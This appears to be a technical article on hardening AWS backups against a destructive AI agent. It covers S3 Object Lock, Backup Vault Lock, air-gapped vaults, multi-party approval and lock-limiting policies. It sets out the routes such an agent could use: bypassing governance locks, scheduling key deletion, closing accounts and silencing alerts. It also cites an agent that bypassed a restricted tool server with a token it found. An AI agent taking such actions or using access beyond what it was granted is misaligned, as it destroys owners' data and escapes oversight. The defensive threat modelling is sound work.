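An agent can try several ways to destroy a backup at once, which may make the owner's response take longer. If it schedules a key for deletion and then closes the account that holds the key, the owner has to reopen the account before cancelling the deletion, and AWS services can take up to 24 hours to restart.

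Railway's new 48-hour delay is long enough for a busy database, because customers complain within minutes, but it could be too short for a volume of old records that nobody opens over a long weekend.

### Four routes in one AWS setup

Suppose a company has a management account, a production account and a backup account in one AWS organisation. An AI agent deploys software to the production account from a computer that also contains an old access key. The key belongs to an administrator in the management account, who can also act as an administrator in the backup account.

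The backup account holds nightly database exports in an S3 bucket, each locked for 30 days in governance mode, and copies of the servers' disks in an AWS Backup vault. Someone put a compliance-mode lock on the vault yesterday, with the minimum grace time of three days. One customer-managed key in the same account encrypts everything. Alerts go to a mailbox that staff read only on working days, so they may not notice an alert for three days, and the company allows one more day to respond. Staff can therefore only count on stopping a delayed attempt to destroy the backups if the delay is longer than four days.

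| Route | Permission needed | Delay before loss | Notice | Can the owner reverse it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance bypass | Bypass governance retention and delete object versions | None | An alert only if the company has set up logging of object deletions | No | Fails |
| Vault lock in its grace time | Remove the vault lock and delete backups | None until the grace time ends | A log entry after the event | The lock can go back on, but deleted backups are gone | Fails |
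| Key deletion | Schedule the key's deletion | 7 days, if the agent picks the minimum | A log entry, and restores fail at once | Yes, until the wait ends | Passes only if the alert works |
| Member-account closure | Close member accounts from the management account | 90 days, though the backups are out of reach at once | An email to the root user's address and a log entry | Yes, but any unpaid bill is due within 30 days | Passes only if the alert works |

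The agent can remove the lock and delete the backups at any point during the vault's three-day grace time, so the grace time doesn't delay deletion.

The other two routes have long enough delays, but the company's alerts run in the management account, where the agent could use the old key to turn them off. The company might then not discover the key deletion until its next restore test, which could be months away. On a strict reading, all four routes fail.

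### Redesigning the setup until it passes

The quickest fix is to revoke the old key and remove it from the computer, and the company should do this today. After that, the agent can't use any of the four routes. But Crane had stored a token that seemed harmless, and somebody will eventually leave another key in the wrong file, so the rest of the redesign assumes that the agent gets back into the management account.

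The company first switches new exports to compliance mode and to S3's own encryption keys, which customers can't delete. The older governance-mode exports remain exposed until their 30 days end.

New disk backups now go to what AWS calls a logically air-gapped vault, which is permanently locked from the start and uses a key that AWS owns unless the customer chooses otherwise. Waiting for the original vault's grace time to end would still have left the backups dependent on the customer-managed key. An agent can no longer use governance bypass, the grace time or key deletion to destroy any new backup.

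The agent could still close the backup account and silence the alerts, so the company moves the nightly exports to an account in a second organisation with different administrators. A program in that account fetches each export, so nothing in the production account needs permission to write there. Once a day, the program also tries to read a small file in the original backup account and checks that the latest export has arrived. If either check fails, it alerts staff by a route that doesn't depend on the first organisation.

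The daily check adds a delay of up to a day, so the company can now take four days to notice a problem and a fifth to stop it. No lock prevents the agent from stopping the exports or filling them with corrupt data, so the company also restores one export every week. That test finds corrupt data within seven days, and the company allows an eighth day to respond.

| Route still open to the agent | Time before loss | Time to notice and stop it |
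|---|---|---|
| Closing the original backup account | 30 days, counting only to the payment deadline | 5 days |
| Stopping the exports and waiting for the locks to end | 30 days for the newest copy | 5 days |
| Corrupting new exports | 30 days for the newest clean copy | 8 days |

The setup now passes. If the agent stops the exports, 25 of the 30 locked copies remain after five days.

The result holds only while the agent cannot obtain the second organisation's credentials. The owner should make a new list of the credentials the agent can obtain whenever it gets a new tool or computer.

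### What an air-gapped vault adds

An air gap normally means that a computer has no network connection. AWS's logically air-gapped vaults are reachable over the network, and "logically" refers to separation by ownership and permissions. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* explains that AWS keeps the backups in an account that belongs to the AWS Backup service, although the vault belongs to the customer's account.

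Every such vault has a compliance-mode lock. In AWS's example, the lock date is the same as the vault's creation time, so an agent has no grace time to use. Customers can set the minimum retention as low as seven days, but the company in the example should choose a longer period, because eight days could pass before its weekly restore test leads to a response.

Customers can't change a vault's encryption key after creating the vault. AWS recommends using the default, a key that AWS owns. If a company's policy requires a customer-managed key, AWS advises keeping it in another account, in a second organisation dedicated to recovery. If the key were in the same account, an agent with broad privileges there could schedule its deletion and make the backups unreadable in as little as seven days.

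If someone closes the customer's account, even backups stored in AWS's own account become permanently inaccessible when the post-closure period ends. During that period, the customer can still restore or copy them, but only if multi-party approval is in place.

### What multi-party approval restores

AWS (2025) introduced multi-party approval for these vaults in June 2025. It mainly helps a company that has lost control of its account regain access to its backups. AWS acknowledges that without it, a customer needs AWS Support's help to regain access if an intruder has taken over the root user or management account, even though the backups are intact.

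Someone using a clean account, ideally one in another organisation, requests access to the vault. The members of an approval team get an email and vote in a web portal. If enough of them agree, AWS creates a "restore access backup vault" in the clean account. This is a view of the original vault and holds no data of its own, so deleting it does not affect the backups. The company can start restoring without waiting to repair the compromised account.

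Approval here controls who can open the backups. The lock already prevents early deletion, but an agent doesn't need the team's consent to close the owning account. If it does so, the team can only help the company copy its data out before the 90 days end.

AWS claimed at the launch that even an intruder with root access to the account can't prevent this kind of recovery. Whether that's true depends on which account the approval team is created in. The launch post tells customers to use their organisation's management account, which an intruder might control. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends creating the team and its logins in a second organisation, which is safer. An administrator of the vault's account then can't detach the team without the team's approval. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* adds that changing or deleting a team also requires that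 team's approval.

This arrangement allows recovery only if the company attached the approval team to the vault before the attack and any customer-managed key still works. AWS can store approval teams only in its Northern Virginia region, so a failure there could delay recovery in other regions.

Email is another weak point. Since 27 May 2026, approvers have had to enter a six-digit code that AWS emails them, according to AWS (2026). The code makes a stolen portal password less useful, but approvers can't vote without access to their mailboxes. If their addresses use a domain registered in the account that the agent closed, AWS may suspend the domain within days, and then the codes won't arrive. An agent that can read the company's email could also see the codes. Approvers should use addresses on a separate domain, hosted outside the systems the agent manages.

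A team has between 3 and 20 members and needs at least two approvals, according to AWS. If it has *m* members and needs *a* approvals, recovery becomes impossible once

*m* − *a* + 1

members are unavailable. With three members and two approvals, losing two people is enough. With five members and two approvals, it takes four. In both cases an impostor needs two approvals, although a larger team offers more people to deceive. A wrongful approval would expose the data but wouldn't delete it, so for a company mainly worried about losing its backups, the larger team is the better choice. Members leave and change jobs, and AWS advises checking regularly that enough of them are still active.

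### Changes that leave the lock intact

An agent can weaken these backups without changing their locks, sometimes while doing useful work. When AWS Backup copies a server image to an air-gapped vault, it briefly shares the image with an account that AWS owns. Many companies run programs that remove unexpected sharing, and AWS warns that this can make the copy fail. An agent told to clean up permissions could have the same effect. The vault would stop receiving new server backups while the old ones expired. AWS advises customers to exclude changes made by AWS Backup from such clean-ups, and an alert for failed copy jobs would catch any remaining failures.

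Locks also don't keep data secret. AWS notes that Vault Lock governs only actions taken through AWS Backup. A user with the right permissions in EC2, Amazon's virtual server service, can't delete a locked disk snapshot but can still share it with another account or move it to a cheaper, slower tier. AWS suggests denying both actions to everyone except the roles that run backups.

### Testing a vendor's claim

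Some vendors now describe their products as safe from agents. Abdelwahab writes that an agent using Railway's MCP server can't "go rogue", because the server offers a fixed set of tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect AI models to outside services. Railway's server also improves security by issuing short-lived tokens, so no long-lived token is left on the disk, and by letting the user choose which projects an agent may reach.

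But the PocketOS agent bypassed that server and sent a request straight to Railway's API with a token it had found. A limited set of tools restrains an agent only if the agent has no other means of access, and the vendor can't know what other keys are on a customer's computer. A buyer should assume such a claim covers only one route and apply the test to the others.

The company can run part of that test in a spare account with no real data, by locking a worthless backup for a day, giving an agent the same permissions as the working agent and asking it to delete the backup. Checking that the locked version still exists and can be restored is better than relying on the agent's report or on error messages. The company should also check whether the attempt produced an alert and how long someone took to read it, because that provides a measured value for *n*.

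If the backup survives, the company has learned only that this agent didn't find a way to destroy it this time. A more capable model may find one next month, and a one-day trial is a poor test of routes that take 7 or 90 days. For those routes, the buyer has to ask the vendor who can delete data early, what happens when an account closes and who controls the key. The buyer can put a documented delay for each route into the formula, but not an assurance that no agent can delete the data.

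### Locks that an agent creates

An agent can also cause lasting harm by locking data for too long. Someone might ask it to make the backups safe from ransomware. It might reasonably choose compliance mode but set a retention period of ten years when 30 days would be enough, leaving the owner to pay to store data that nobody can delete.

The same test applies to a lock set by mistake, which is harmless if the owner can notice and remove it before it becomes permanent. S3's compliance mode fails this test because its locks are permanent immediately. An ordinary AWS Backup vault has a minimum grace period of three days, which is less than the four days the company in the example initially needed. A longer grace period would give the owner more time to catch mistakes but would leave the backups exposed for longer.

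The company can avoid this conflict by keeping the vault empty until its lock becomes permanent. It can set a grace time of a week, check the settings, and start sending backups there once the week is over. The vault then holds no backups that an agent could delete during the grace time. If the settings are wrong, the company can delete the vault and create another, since AWS lets customers delete an empty vault even after its lock becomes permanent.

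Policies can also limit the locks an agent can create. AWS's *How to enforce Minimum and Maximum Retention Periods* describes a service control policy that rejects a new vault lock unless its minimum retention is exactly 7 days and its maximum is exactly 90. It also rejects a lock that omits either value, because a vault without a maximum could accept backups with no end date. The limits also cover new air-gapped vaults, which matters because their locks have no grace time. AWS warns that the policy doesn't affect existing locks. Companies should therefore put it in place before giving an agent access to AWS Backup.

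The S3 resource control policy that Keinan recommends in the article for DoiT can block Object Lock as a whole, but not compliance mode alone. Neither it nor a service control policy applies to the management account, so an agent with credentials for that account could still create permanent locks in it. This is another reason to keep agents out of that account.

The agent that maintains the company's systems rarely needs permission to set locks. The backup program can have permission to set locks of up to 30 days, the length it uses every night. For longer locks, Grigorev's arrangement for destructive commands would work well. The agent writes the proposed change, and a person checks the mode, the number of days and the amount of data before applying it.
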